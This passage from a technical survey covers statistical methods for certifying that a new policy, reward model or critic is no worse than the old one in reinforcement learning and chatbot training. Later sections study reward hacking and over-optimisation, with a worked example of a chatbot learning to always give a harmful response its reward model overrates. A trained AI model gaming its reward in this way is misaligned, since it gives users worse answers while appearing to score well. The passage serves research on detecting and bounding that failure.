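|X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible return. The estimated gain is the difference between the two policies in a model of the environment fitted to the log. A higher threshold shrinks the first term, but it also leaves fewer actions that the policy may change, so the estimated gain tends to shrink too. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the developers know the baseline's probabilities, that the baseline collected the data, and that the log records a bounded reward for each action.

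In the main experiment, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the far corner. Its moves go in the wrong direction 25% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy scores 0.6. For each dataset size, Laroche and colleagues drew 100,000 random datasets and used each of several methods to train a policy on every dataset. They measured the average score over all runs and over the worst 1%.

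A standard method that assumes the fitted model is accurate beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the method overestimated those that happened to turn out well. The 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues was nearly safe but performed well below the best policy. SPIBB matched or beat the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, with slight exceptions when the threshold was low and there were only ten trajectories. With a threshold of 20, it was safe and came close to the best policy on large datasets.

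The theorem doesn't explain this success. With 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 5%, a largest return of 1 and a threshold of 10, the first term of ζ is about 181, while the best possible improvement in this grid is 0.2. Guaranteeing any improvement would require a threshold above eight million. In practice, researchers choose the threshold by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up, uses 10 because it seemed the best compromise. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at such thresholds therefore comes from experiments on small simulated problems.

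Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which lets the new policy lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This rule was usually safer than the original, even though the proof no longer applies. This is probably because a reasonable baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often bad. When a random policy collected the data instead, the looser rule did slightly worse than the original.

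SPIBB has an advantage over importance weighting on long tasks. The largest loss its guarantee allows grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter, so the counts it needs grow with the square of that number. Laroche and colleagues note that the data needed for importance weighting grow exponentially.

SPIBB is harder to apply to a chatbot that writes its own answers, because prompts and responses rarely repeat. Laroche and colleagues faced a similar problem in a simulated helicopter task with continuous states, and replaced the counts with a sum over similar states in the log. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions, an ordinary deep-learning method produced policies much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version improved average performance at every threshold of 1 or more, and also improved the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. Helicopter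 states can be compared using a few physical measurements, but chatbot developers would have to choose a measure of similarity between prompts, and the theorem would not cover errors in that choice.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, that developers often don't know the baseline's probabilities, for example when the baseline is the judgement of a group of doctors. SPIBB does much worse when it has to estimate them. The paper's method changes a decision only if the number of examples of another action in the log meets a threshold and that action seems at least as good as the usual choice. Otherwise, it explicitly defers to the doctor. Its bound depends on the threshold and not on the number of states and actions, so it is tighter than SPIBB's in large problems.

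### Comparing both policies in the same environment

SPIBB builds on an earlier method by Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. They also fit a model of the environment to the log, which gives the probabilities of the next state after each action. From the number of observations, they calculate how far these probabilities could be from the true ones. All environments within these margins form a set Ξ, which contains the real environment with probability at least 1 − δ. The method then looks for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline:

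max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of [ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π₀,ξ)],

where ρ(π,ξ) is the performance of policy π in environment ξ. The baseline's gain over itself is zero, so the best worst-case gain is never negative. If no other policy has a guaranteed gain, the method can always return the baseline.

A more traditional approach finds the policy with the highest worst-case return and accepts it only if this is at least the baseline's best-case return. Petrik and colleagues give a simple example of an improvement that this test rejects. Suppose there are two possible environments. The baseline returns 10 in one and −10 in the other, while the candidate returns 11 and −9. The candidate is better by 1 in both environments, but the test rejects it because its worst-case return of −9 is below the baseline's best-case return of 10. The baseline would also fail the test against itself, because its own worst-case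 return is −10.

The traditional test in effect compares the candidate's performance in its worst environment with the baseline's performance in its best one. Petrik and colleagues instead calculate the difference between the two policies within each environment, then take the minimum of those differences. The chatbot developers gained precision similarly by having both chatbots answer the same 400 prompts. The worst-case difference is never smaller than the candidate's worst case minus the baseline's best case, so any policy that passes the traditional test also has a guaranteed gain by the newer measure.

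Another drawback of maximising the worst-case return is that it favours policies that avoid uncertainty. In the grid experiment, Laroche and colleagues found that such policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, instead of heading for the goal. Such a policy would have a large worst-case loss against a baseline that sometimes reaches the goal, so the objective of Petrik and colleagues would rule it out.

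The best policy under this objective may need to choose at random. Another of their examples has two possible environments. One action gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Either action alone has a guaranteed gain of zero, but a policy that chooses each with probability 0.5 gains 0.5 on average in both environments.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Even finding the worst environment for a given policy is NP-hard, because the same environment has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. The problem becomes tractable if the developers know exactly how the environment responds to the baseline's actions. The baseline's performance is then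 a constant, so they only need to maximise the new policy's worst-case return.

Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the actions the baseline takes, reasoning that the baseline usually generated the data. They tested it on buying and selling electricity with a battery. The physics of the battery are well understood, so only the changes between ten price levels were uncertain. The approximation beat the alternatives in most cases, though over only five runs. Laroche and colleagues object that it has no safety proof, and that if the baseline takes every action some of the time, the method treats the whole model as exact and offers no protection.

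The margins can also be too wide to be useful. Petrik and colleagues measure them as the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which is at most 2. For a grid with 25 states and δ = 5%, their formula gives a margin above 2 until an action has 13 observations in a state. Until then, the method treats every possible response of the environment to that action as plausible. This analysis covers only uncertainty about the environment, because Petrik and colleagues assume a known reward. The worst case over a set of possible rewards is a separate problem.

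### Capping how much more likely an action can become

For a language model, it is hard to count states or model the environment, but easy to calculate how likely a response is under the old and new policies. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, base their method on the ratio of these two probabilities. The developers start with a safe policy π₀ whose rate of constraint violations, such as false medical claims, is acceptable. They then train a new policy in any way they like, and cap it:

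π_c(a|x) ∝ min(π_new(a|x), c × π₀(a|x)).

The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. When the cap c is very low, the capped policy is the same as the safe one, and it approaches the new policy as c rises.

Suppose the safe policy gives a short answer 80% of the time and a detailed answer 20% of the time, and the new policy reverses these figures. With c = 1, the minimum is 0.2 for both answers, so the capped policy gives each answer half the time. With c = 0.5, the minimum is 0.2 for the short answer and 0.1 for the detailed one, so the capped policy gives the detailed answer a third of the time.

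The developers use data from the safe policy to choose the cap. Suppose a calibration set of 100 of its answers, held out from training, contains 80 short answers with four violations and 20 detailed answers with three. The developers want a violation rate of at most 10%. They start with the lowest cap and work upwards. For each cap, they use importance weights to estimate the capped policy's violation rate. Each estimate includes one imaginary answer that counts as a violation and has the largest possible weight, to allow for the worst case in the next answer. The estimate is 7.9% for c = 0.25, which reproduces the safe policy, 9.8% for c = 0.5 and 12.2% for c = 1. If they consider only these caps, they choose c = 0.5.

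To use the capped policy, the system draws an answer from one of the two original policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio. It repeats this until it accepts an answer. The method can therefore make partial use of a candidate that a safety test would reject, but it needs extra computation to generate the rejected answers.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that

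expected loss ≤ limit + max(limit, 1 − limit) × s,

where s measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if a single calibration example were replaced. The guarantee is therefore slightly looser than the limit the developers set, unless the choice of cap is very stable. It also assumes that the mix of prompts doesn't change. After several rounds of training, the exact weights are too expensive to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

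In one experiment, a small language model designed strings of 32 symbols in a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules, and was trained repeatedly on its own scored proposals. Many strings are infeasible, and proposing one counts as a violation. Without a cap on the share of infeasible proposals, that share quickly rose above 80%. With a cap, it stayed under control and the scores still improved. Caps above 60% gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a separate optimisation task with a limit of 40%, the capped version stayed well below the limit in all three settings. The uncapped version exceeded it each time, and its results were no better.

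These results show good control of average violation rates, but a bound on the expected loss is weaker in one important respect than the certificates of Thomas and colleagues. It limits only the average loss over the calibration data that the developers might have drawn. Suppose the procedure produces a policy with a 5% violation rate nine times out of ten, and one with a 55% rate the tenth time. The average is 10%, so the procedure meets a 10% limit even though one deployment in ten far exceeds it. A high-confidence method with δ = 5% would exceed the limit at most 5% of the time. To get the same assurance from a bound on the average, the developers would have to set the limit at 0.5%. Prinster and colleagues argue that neither kind of guarantee is strictly better. High-confidence bounds protect against the worst outcomes but are more conservative, while bounds on the expected loss are tighter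 on average but permit occasional violations. However, developers who deploy one policy to all their users get only one draw, so the average over other possible draws is of little use to them.

Unlike the others, this method guarantees only that violations stay below a limit, and doesn't compare the new policy with the old one. In the example, the safe policy's violation rate in the calibration data was 7%, and the capped policy's estimated rate, without the imaginary answer, is 8.3%, so the method accepts a policy that is probably worse than the baseline on the measure it controls. It also doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

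### What the methods assume about the reward

None of the four methods covers a change to the reward itself, but parts of some can be reused after one. The counts in SPIBB and the set of plausible environments describe what happened after each action, regardless of the reward. If developers replace reward model A with reward model B, they can rescore the old log with B and run either method again, but the new guarantee would apply only under B.

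| Method | Assumption about the reward | After a change of reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | Fixed, between 0 and R, observable in new runs | Measure the policy advantage again |
| SPIBB | Fixed, bounded, recorded for every logged action | Rescore the log and retrain; the counts remain valid |
| Robust baseline regret | Fixed, bounded and known | Solve the problem again; the set of environments remains valid |
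| Conformal policy control | None, but the loss must be fixed, bounded and recorded | Choose a new cap for the retrained policy; relabel the data if the loss changes too |

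## What could "not worse" mean for a reward model?

Developers can't compare two reward models by their average scores, as they can with two chatbots. Suppose they replace reward model r₀ with r₁ = 2r₀ + 3. Every positive score goes up. In the earlier example, the Ramaphosa answer goes from 2.0 to 7.0 and the Zuma answer from 0.5 to 4.0. But r₁ ranks all responses, and all chatbots, exactly as r₀ did, so nothing has improved. The switch to r₁ would still pass a test of average scores, and the switch back to r₀ would fail it.

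### Changes that leave the best policy the same

For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which policies are best. In longer tasks, adding a constant to each step's reward can matter, because it favours longer or shorter episodes. But another kind of change, potential-based shaping, is harmless in any environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as

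R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ gives each state a number, with zero for the end of an episode. Suppose a customer-support chatbot has Φ = 5 for a clarified request and 0 for a new one, and γ is 0.9. Asking a clarifying question earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Closing the clarified request then costs 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the two cancel. The same happens on every path, so all policies gain or lose the same amount.

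A certificate usually compares two imperfect policies, so leaving the best policy unchanged is not enough. Suppose chatbot P scores 1 on coding prompts and 0 on medical prompts, Q scores 0 and 2, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. Q then has the higher average, 1 to 0.5. Tripling only the coding scores leaves the best answer to every prompt the same, but P now leads by 1.5 to 1. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that leave the expected reward of each action in each state the same.

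Scale does matter in chatbot training, because of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the best policy under the penalised objective is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. If the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers equally often and no others, and β is 1, the best policy under r₀ gives the Ramaphosa answer 82% of the time. Under r₁ the figure is 95%. The added 3 has no effect, because it cancels in Z(x).

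The Bradley–Terry loss leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, rather than a single constant overall, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. It compares only responses to the same prompt, so developers could add 10 to every score on medical prompts and subtract 4 on coding prompts without changing any predicted preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward models that differ only in this way have the same best policy under the penalised objective, so the constants don't affect the trained chatbot either. They also cancel in the test with 400 prompts, because both chatbots answer the same prompts.

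These per-prompt constants do matter when developers use scores to compare responses to different prompts, for example to filter training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of a pool of rated responses. It then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which changes no ranking within a prompt. For all six models, the responses selected with the adjusted scores were less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The largest loss was for a model trained only on pairwise comparisons, so its constants held useful information even though its training loss did not determine them.

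### Predicting trusted labels

To say whether one reward model is worse than another, developers need a measure of quality, U, that doesn't depend on either. U could be the judgement of an expert panel, or whether a program passes its tests. Another reward model trained on similar data is a poor choice for U. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that policies could exploit even a group of reward models, because all its members made similar errors.

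The simplest claim to certify with such a measure is the prediction claim, that the new reward model, B, predicts trusted labels no worse than the old one, A. Developers draw fresh pairs of responses, ask the experts which response in each pair is better, and check which one each reward model scores higher. Neither the scale nor the constants affect the result.

The standard method is McNemar's test, which *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies to reward models. Suppose A and B choose differently on 170 of 1,000 pairs, and the experts side with B on 100 of these and with A on 70. The other 830 pairs don't affect the comparison, because the two models are both right or both wrong on them. If the models were equally accurate, B would win each disagreement with probability 1/2, and its chance of winning at least 100 would be about 1.3%. The developers can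 therefore certify at the 5% level that B is more accurate. With 300 pairs and similar proportions, B would win 30 of 51 disagreements. Equally accurate models would give B at least 30 wins about 13% of the time, so the developers could not certify B at the 5% level.

This version of the test requires B to be better. To certify that B is not worse, the developers choose a tolerance, such as two percentage points, and show that any loss of accuracy is smaller than that. Failing to find a loss isn't enough. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a new model is worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that approves the model unless the data show significant harm approves it 56% of the time. A rule that requires the lower confidence bound to be within the tolerance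 approves it less than 0.1% of the time.

The gap is even larger when developers check many groups of users. In a simulation with 32 groups, one of which did slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, the lax rule approved the harmful model in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. The lax rule corrected for making 32 comparisons, which made harm harder to detect. The strict rule needs no such correction because a model must pass every group's test, and a model that is bad for one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But a good model must also pass all 32 tests, so approving one takes more data.

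The number of pairs needed depends mainly on the tolerance. Suppose A and B are equally accurate and disagree on 17% of pairs. For an 80% chance of passing, B needs about 420 pairs with a tolerance of five points and about 2,600 with a tolerance of two, using a normal approximation. A formula from Zhang and colleagues that avoids the approximation gives about 45,000. Measuring the models separately would be less precise than comparing them on the same pairs. For example, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a margin of about three points either way for a single model's accuracy on roughly 1,000 pairs.

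Labels are the main expense, but the experts need to judge only the pairs on which A and B disagree, about 450 of the 2,600. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proves that this saving is valid when the error depends only on a model's prediction and the correct label, as it does for a reward model that picks the better of two responses. In Balachandran's tests on other classifiers, updates that needed labels required a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample. If two models disagree less often than the tolerance, developers need no labels. This is unlikely for a retrained reward model, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that repeated training runs with identical settings ordered 15% to 19% of pairs differently.

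Experts also disagree with each other, so there may be no single correct label. For this case, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose leaving out each of at least three annotators in turn and using a paired t-test with a tolerance to check whether a language-model judge matches the remaining annotators as well as the omitted person does. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators. The test can be run with 50 to 100 items.

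That test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and measures how much agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by a tenth, so if three annotators have an agreement score of 0.60, the panel that includes the judge must score above 0.56. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed, and about 100 items were often enough. But these tests show only that a judge can stand in for a typical annotator. A and B could both pass even if B is somewhat worse than A.

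The prediction claim covers only responses like those in the sample, used in the same way. In another experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the reward model that was most accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%) selected responses across prompts that people rated 0.12 points lower. Training a chatbot also changes the responses that the reward model scores, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better chatbot.

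### Testing the policy that comes out of training

The policy claim is that a chatbot trained on B does no worse on U than one trained on A. Developers have both chatbots answer the same fresh prompts and ask the experts to rate the answers. They then apply the earlier test with 400 prompts, using expert ratings in place of a reward model's scores. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40, developers need about 400 prompts for two equally good chatbots to pass with a tolerance of 0.05, or about 2,500 with a tolerance of 0.02.

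Nearly every prompt needs expert ratings, because two chatbots rarely write identical answers. Balachandran's method doesn't cover this case. The developers can save some work by storing the old chatbot's results. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) points out that 256 new evaluations then give 256 comparisons instead of 128. If the developers chose the old chatbot because it did well on those same prompts, its stored results probably overstate its quality, which usually makes it harder for the new chatbot to pass.

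A fair test of the reward model also needs a control. If the new chatbot has trained for longer than the old one, the extra training may explain its gains. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) includes such a control for a change to an image classifier's learning rate. Accuracy on held-out images rose from 65.4% to 77.4% with the new rate, compared with 68.8% when training continued at the old rate. For a reward model, the control is a chatbot trained on A for as long as the new chatbot.

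The policy claim is an ordinary policy certificate with U as the measure. It is strong evidence about the chatbot that developers want to release, and it holds even if nobody understands why B worked. It is weaker evidence about B. Skalse and colleagues observe in *STARC* that training a policy and then scoring it is expensive and makes it hard to tell a bad reward model from bad training. The next chatbot trained on B might also exploit flaws in B that this one did not.

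### Limiting the loss from every possible policy

The regret claim covers all policies that developers might train on B. Regret here is the quality lost, as measured by U, when developers choose one policy over another because B scores it at least as high. A simple version of the argument starts by putting B on the same scale as U, with a suitable constant for each prompt. Suppose every response's score under B is then within e of its true quality. Writing U(π) and B(π) for a policy's averages, if B(π₂) ≥ B(π₁), then

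U(π₁) − U(π₂) ≤ [B(π₁) + e] − [B(π₂) − e] ≤ 2e.

If e is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss from relying on B is at most 0.10. But e is the largest error on any possible response, so if B overrates just one strange answer by 0.5, the bound becomes 1, which is the whole scale. The old chatbot may never write that answer, so a random sample of its responses wouldn't reveal the problem. A chatbot trained on B could still learn to write it all the time.

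*STARC* extends this reasoning to tasks with many steps. It removes the effects of shaping and scale from two reward functions and measures the distance d between the results. For the two answers about South Africa, r₀ gives 2.0 and 0.5, and r₁ gives 7.0 and 4.0. Subtracting each function's average gives ±0.75 and ±1.5. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst answer gives ±0.5 in both cases, so the distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times d times the range of U. They also prove a matching lower bound, which means that if d is large, some pair of policies will have large regret. Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

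A certificate based on this distance is hard to obtain because it requires the true reward and a reliable estimate of d. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues used samples to estimate the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it. The true distance was zero, but the estimate was about 0.9, probably because random errors add up instead of cancelling. For a reward function with its sign reversed, the estimate was about 1.7. The estimates ranked the reward functions as expected, but a regret bound needs the actual size of the distance. Even an exact distance gives only a rough comparison between A and B, because the upper and lower bounds have different constants, so B could be slightly closer to U than A is and still allow a larger loss.

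Developers can test a weaker claim if they limit how far the policy may move. Suppose the new chatbot may be at most c times as likely as the old one to give any particular response. B's average error on the new chatbot's responses is then at most c times its average error on the old chatbot's responses, and developers can estimate the latter from a sample. If B's average error on the old chatbot's responses is 0.02 and c is 3, its average error on the new chatbot's responses is at most 0.06. A new chatbot that B scores at least as high as the old one can therefore be worse by at most 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. This guarantee covers every policy within the limit, but it weakens as c increases.

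### One trained model or the method that produces it

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same method produces a different model each time. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish certifying a frozen checkpoint, meaning one trained model, from certifying a training procedure. Each observation is a new test example when certifying a checkpoint, but a new pair of training runs, one with the old method and one with the new, when certifying a procedure. Testing one reward model on 10,000 pairs of responses gives a precise result for that model but only one observation of the procedure.

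*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) shows the difference with robot arms. The researchers tested some checkpoints twice on the same ten object placements, and the two scores didn't always match. They also retrained policies with different random seeds. For SmolVLA, one of the four types of policy, whether the arm started moving at all varied from seed to seed. A certificate for a checkpoint that starts reliably would therefore not cover one trained with a different seed.

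Certifying a procedure takes much more work than certifying a checkpoint because it requires repeated training runs. If two procedures are equally good, the new one has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of winning all five paired runs. Five is therefore the smallest number of runs that can pass a simple win-or-lose test at the 5% level, and with only five, a single loss means failure. For the policy claim, each run includes training a chatbot. Developers who will use one reward model to train one chatbot need only checkpoint certificates. If they refit the reward model every month with the same method, they need evidence about the procedure or a new test each time.

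### Which assumptions still hold

Wu and colleagues require their method to leave the evaluator unchanged, so a new evaluator needs its own argument. The table shows what happens to the assumptions behind Thomas and colleagues' certificates when developers change the reward model and use U as the measure.

| Assumption for a policy certificate | Does it survive? | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
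| The mechanism that produces rewards is fixed | Yes, if U is fixed; no, if A or B is the measure | The same experts, instructions and rating scale throughout the test |
| Returns lie within known limits | Yes for right-or-wrong predictions and fixed rating scales; often no for raw scores | A bounded measure |
| The old policy's action probabilities are known | No longer needed for fresh tests | The same pairs for both reward models, or the same prompts for both chatbots |
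| The old policy could take every action the candidate takes | Only in a new form, and it often fails | Labelled responses like those the next chatbot will write |
| Trajectories are independent | Yes, with care | Separate prompts, or an analysis that treats all pairs from one prompt as a unit |
| Test data are separate from training data | Yes | New labels, because a refit may use all the earlier ones |
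| Each test set is for one candidate, or the test is stricter | Yes | A frozen reward model before labelling begins |
| The log records rewards correctly | It becomes an assumption about the labels | Evidence that the experts' judgements measure the intended standard |

### Critics have a fixed target

Certifying a new critic is easier, because the correct estimates depend only on the reward function, the policy and the environment. Once these are fixed, developers can run the policy and compare the critic's estimates with the returns. For a chatbot, the frozen reward model supplies the rewards, so the test needs no human labels.

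Individual returns are noisy, but the noise doesn't favour either critic. If V is the true value of a state, G is an observed return and v is a critic's estimate, then

average of (G − v)² = variance of G + (V − v)².

Suppose the true value is 7 and returns have a standard deviation of 2. An old critic that estimates 6 has an average squared error of 1 + 4 = 5, and a new one that estimates 7.5 has an error of 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. The return variance of 4 is the same for both, so the difference of 0.75 comes entirely from the critics' estimates. Developers can calculate this difference for each held-out episode and apply a paired test. They should first average over the states within each episode, because those states' returns overlap heavily.

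A critic's estimates have a correct absolute level, unlike a reward model's scores. In the chatbot setting, switching from r₀ to r₁ changes a true value of 7 to 17, even though the ranking of chatbots stays the same. The critic's certificate is then no longer valid, but developers can rescore the saved responses and test both critics again.

The certificate also stops being valid when the policy changes, which happens at every update in ordinary training, so it is most useful when developers replace the critic of a fixed policy. Even then, it covers only the average error over the states that the policy visits. Kakade and Langford's bound on the harm from a greedy update depends on the largest error in any state, so a critic can be certified and still lead to a worse policy.

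## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A new reward model can predict people's judgements better than the old one and still produce a much worse chatbot. Suppose each prompt has three possible responses, a, b and d, with true values of 1, 0.9 and 0. The chatbot gives a and b 49.5% of the time each and d the remaining 1%, so its average value is about 0.94. The old reward model always ranks d last but ranks b above a on 10% of prompts. The new one always ranks d first, then a, then b.

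To compare the two models, the developers sample pairs of different responses from the chatbot. About 96.1% of the pairs consist of a and b, and the rest include d. The old model is right on every pair with d and on 90% of the a–b pairs, so its accuracy is about 90.4%. The new model is right on all the a–b pairs and wrong on the rest, so its accuracy is 96.1%. In a test with 1,000 pairs, the models would typically disagree on 135, with the new model right on 96 and the old model right on 39. McNemar's test would easily find this difference significant. But a policy that always gives the response the model scores highest has an average value of 0.99 if it uses the old model and 0 if it uses the new one.

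Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem for two reasons. It counts mistakes equally regardless of their size, although confusing a with b lowers the reward by 0.1 and preferring d to a lowers it by 1. It also weights each mistake by how often the old chatbot writes the responses involved, and training changes those frequencies.

Developers don't usually optimise this far, because of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Suppose the new model scores the responses 1, 0.9 and 1.1, while the old one gives their true values, apart from the swaps. The formula for the best policy under the penalised objective then gives these average true values:

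| Penalty weight β | Trained on the old model | Trained on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 0.2 | 0.960 | 0.943 |
| 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| 0.05 | 0.980 | 0.873 |
| 0.02 | 0.989 | 0.251 |
| No penalty | 0.990 | 0 |

With a heavy penalty, the new reward model improves the chatbot slightly. As the penalty weakens, the chatbot's score under the new model keeps rising while its true value falls, which is called over-optimisation.

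### A small average error can hide a large loss

The new model's average error on the chatbot's responses is also small, at 0.011, because it is wrong only about d, which it overrates by 1.1. If the chatbot gave d to only one prompt in 10,000, the average error would be about 0.0001, and training without a penalty would still produce a chatbot that always gives d. Therefore, no average error above zero is small enough, on its own, to rule out a large regret.

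Developers can limit the new chatbot's regret if the old chatbot gives every possible response with probability at least p. If the reward model's average error on the old chatbot's responses is ε, no single error is larger than ε/p. Regret is at most twice the largest error, or 2ε/p. With p = 1%, an average error of 0.0005 would guarantee regret of at most 0.1. But for free text, p is far too small for this bound to be useful. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word responses, so at least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ or less.

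The penalty gives a more useful condition. If the scores for a prompt differ by at most R, the best penalised policy can't make any response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as before. In the example, R is 0.2, so the limit is 7.4 when β is 0.1. The new model's average error on the trained chatbot's responses is then at most 7.4 × 0.011, or about 0.08. The trained chatbot can therefore be worse than the old one by at most about 0.09, and the actual loss is 0.005. But when β is 0.02, the limit is about 22,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

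The same exponential appears in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025), which compares the best penalised policy for a true reward with the best one for an imperfect reward. Its coverage coefficient is the first policy's probability of writing a response divided by the second's, averaged over the first policy's responses, and equals 1 if the policies are identical. If the two rewards differ by at most 0.2 on every response, the coefficient is at most 1.5 when β is 1 and at most 55 when β is 0.1. When the coefficient is low, the second policy still writes the first policy's responses fairly often, so people get a chance to judge them.

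Extra labels don't help if the data lack the necessary responses. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes each situation and action by a list of features. If the data leave out any direction in feature space that the best policy uses, no choice of which items to label can recover that direction.

How much the data must cover also depends on how developers choose the policy. Under the bounds in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, needs data that cover every policy the candidate reward models might favour. A pessimistic policy, which avoids actions with uncertain rewards, needs less coverage.

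### When raising one reward can never lower another

A reward model would be safe to optimise without any penalty if raising its score could never lower the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

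Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1. If the designers reward it for the attic and the bedroom but forget the kitchen, the proxy reward never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, although it can score them equally. If they reward it only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more.

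The better proxy works only because this robot never acts at random. Suppose another robot cleans the whole house on a random 40% of days and does nothing on the rest. It averages a true reward of 1.2 and a proxy reward of 0.8. A robot that cleans only the attic every day scores 1 on both measures, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when policies can be random, two reward functions are unhackable over all policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reasoning is easiest to follow with mixed policies, such as a robot that cleans the whole house on some days and follows the worst policy on the rest. Any other policy has the same value as some mixture under the true reward and some mixture under the proxy. For example, cleaning only the attic is worth as much as cleaning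 the whole house on one-third of days under the true reward, and on half of days under the proxy. Any mixture in between, such as 40%, is therefore better than cleaning the attic under the true reward but worse under the proxy. These reversals disappear only if the two shares are equal for every policy, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It applies to chatbots because they sample their responses at random. No refit can guarantee that every chatbot with a higher score is at least as good, unless the reward model already ranks all chatbots correctly.

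The theorem doesn't establish how large the losses are or whether training would find them. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict, since it counts excellent policies that score badly, which training is unlikely to reach. They also prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave the same way, some imperfect but informative proxy is unhackable. This result applies to developers choosing among ten saved chatbots, but they would have to measure the true quality of all ten to know whether their reward model is such a proxy. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

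*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is closer to a policy certificate. By this definition, the chatbots trained on the new model in the table hack it when β is 0.1 or less. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. The new model meets this condition, with a correlation of 0.19, so a positive correlation gives little protection against hacking.

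### Distances between reward functions

Developers could measure how far a reward model is from the true reward instead of counting correct rankings. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one such measure, EPIC. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, EPIC subtracts each prompt's average score from both reward functions and then computes the correlation ρ between the results. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and per-prompt constants, and 1 for opposite rewards.

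The distance accounts for the size of mistakes, which helps in the example. If the three responses are weighted equally, the old model's distance from the true values is 0.03 and the new model's is 0.95. If they are weighted by how often the chatbot gives them, the distances are 0.15 and 0.64, which still favours the old model. But if the chatbot gives d in response to only one prompt in 10,000, the distances become 0.31 and 0.11. The new model then has the smaller distance, although unpenalised training on it still leads to d every time. A distance calculated on the old chatbot's responses can therefore fail in the same way as accuracy.

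EPIC also has a regret bound. If developers use the best policy for reward B instead of the best policy for the true reward A, the loss is at most

16K × ‖A‖ × D(A,B)/(1 − γ),
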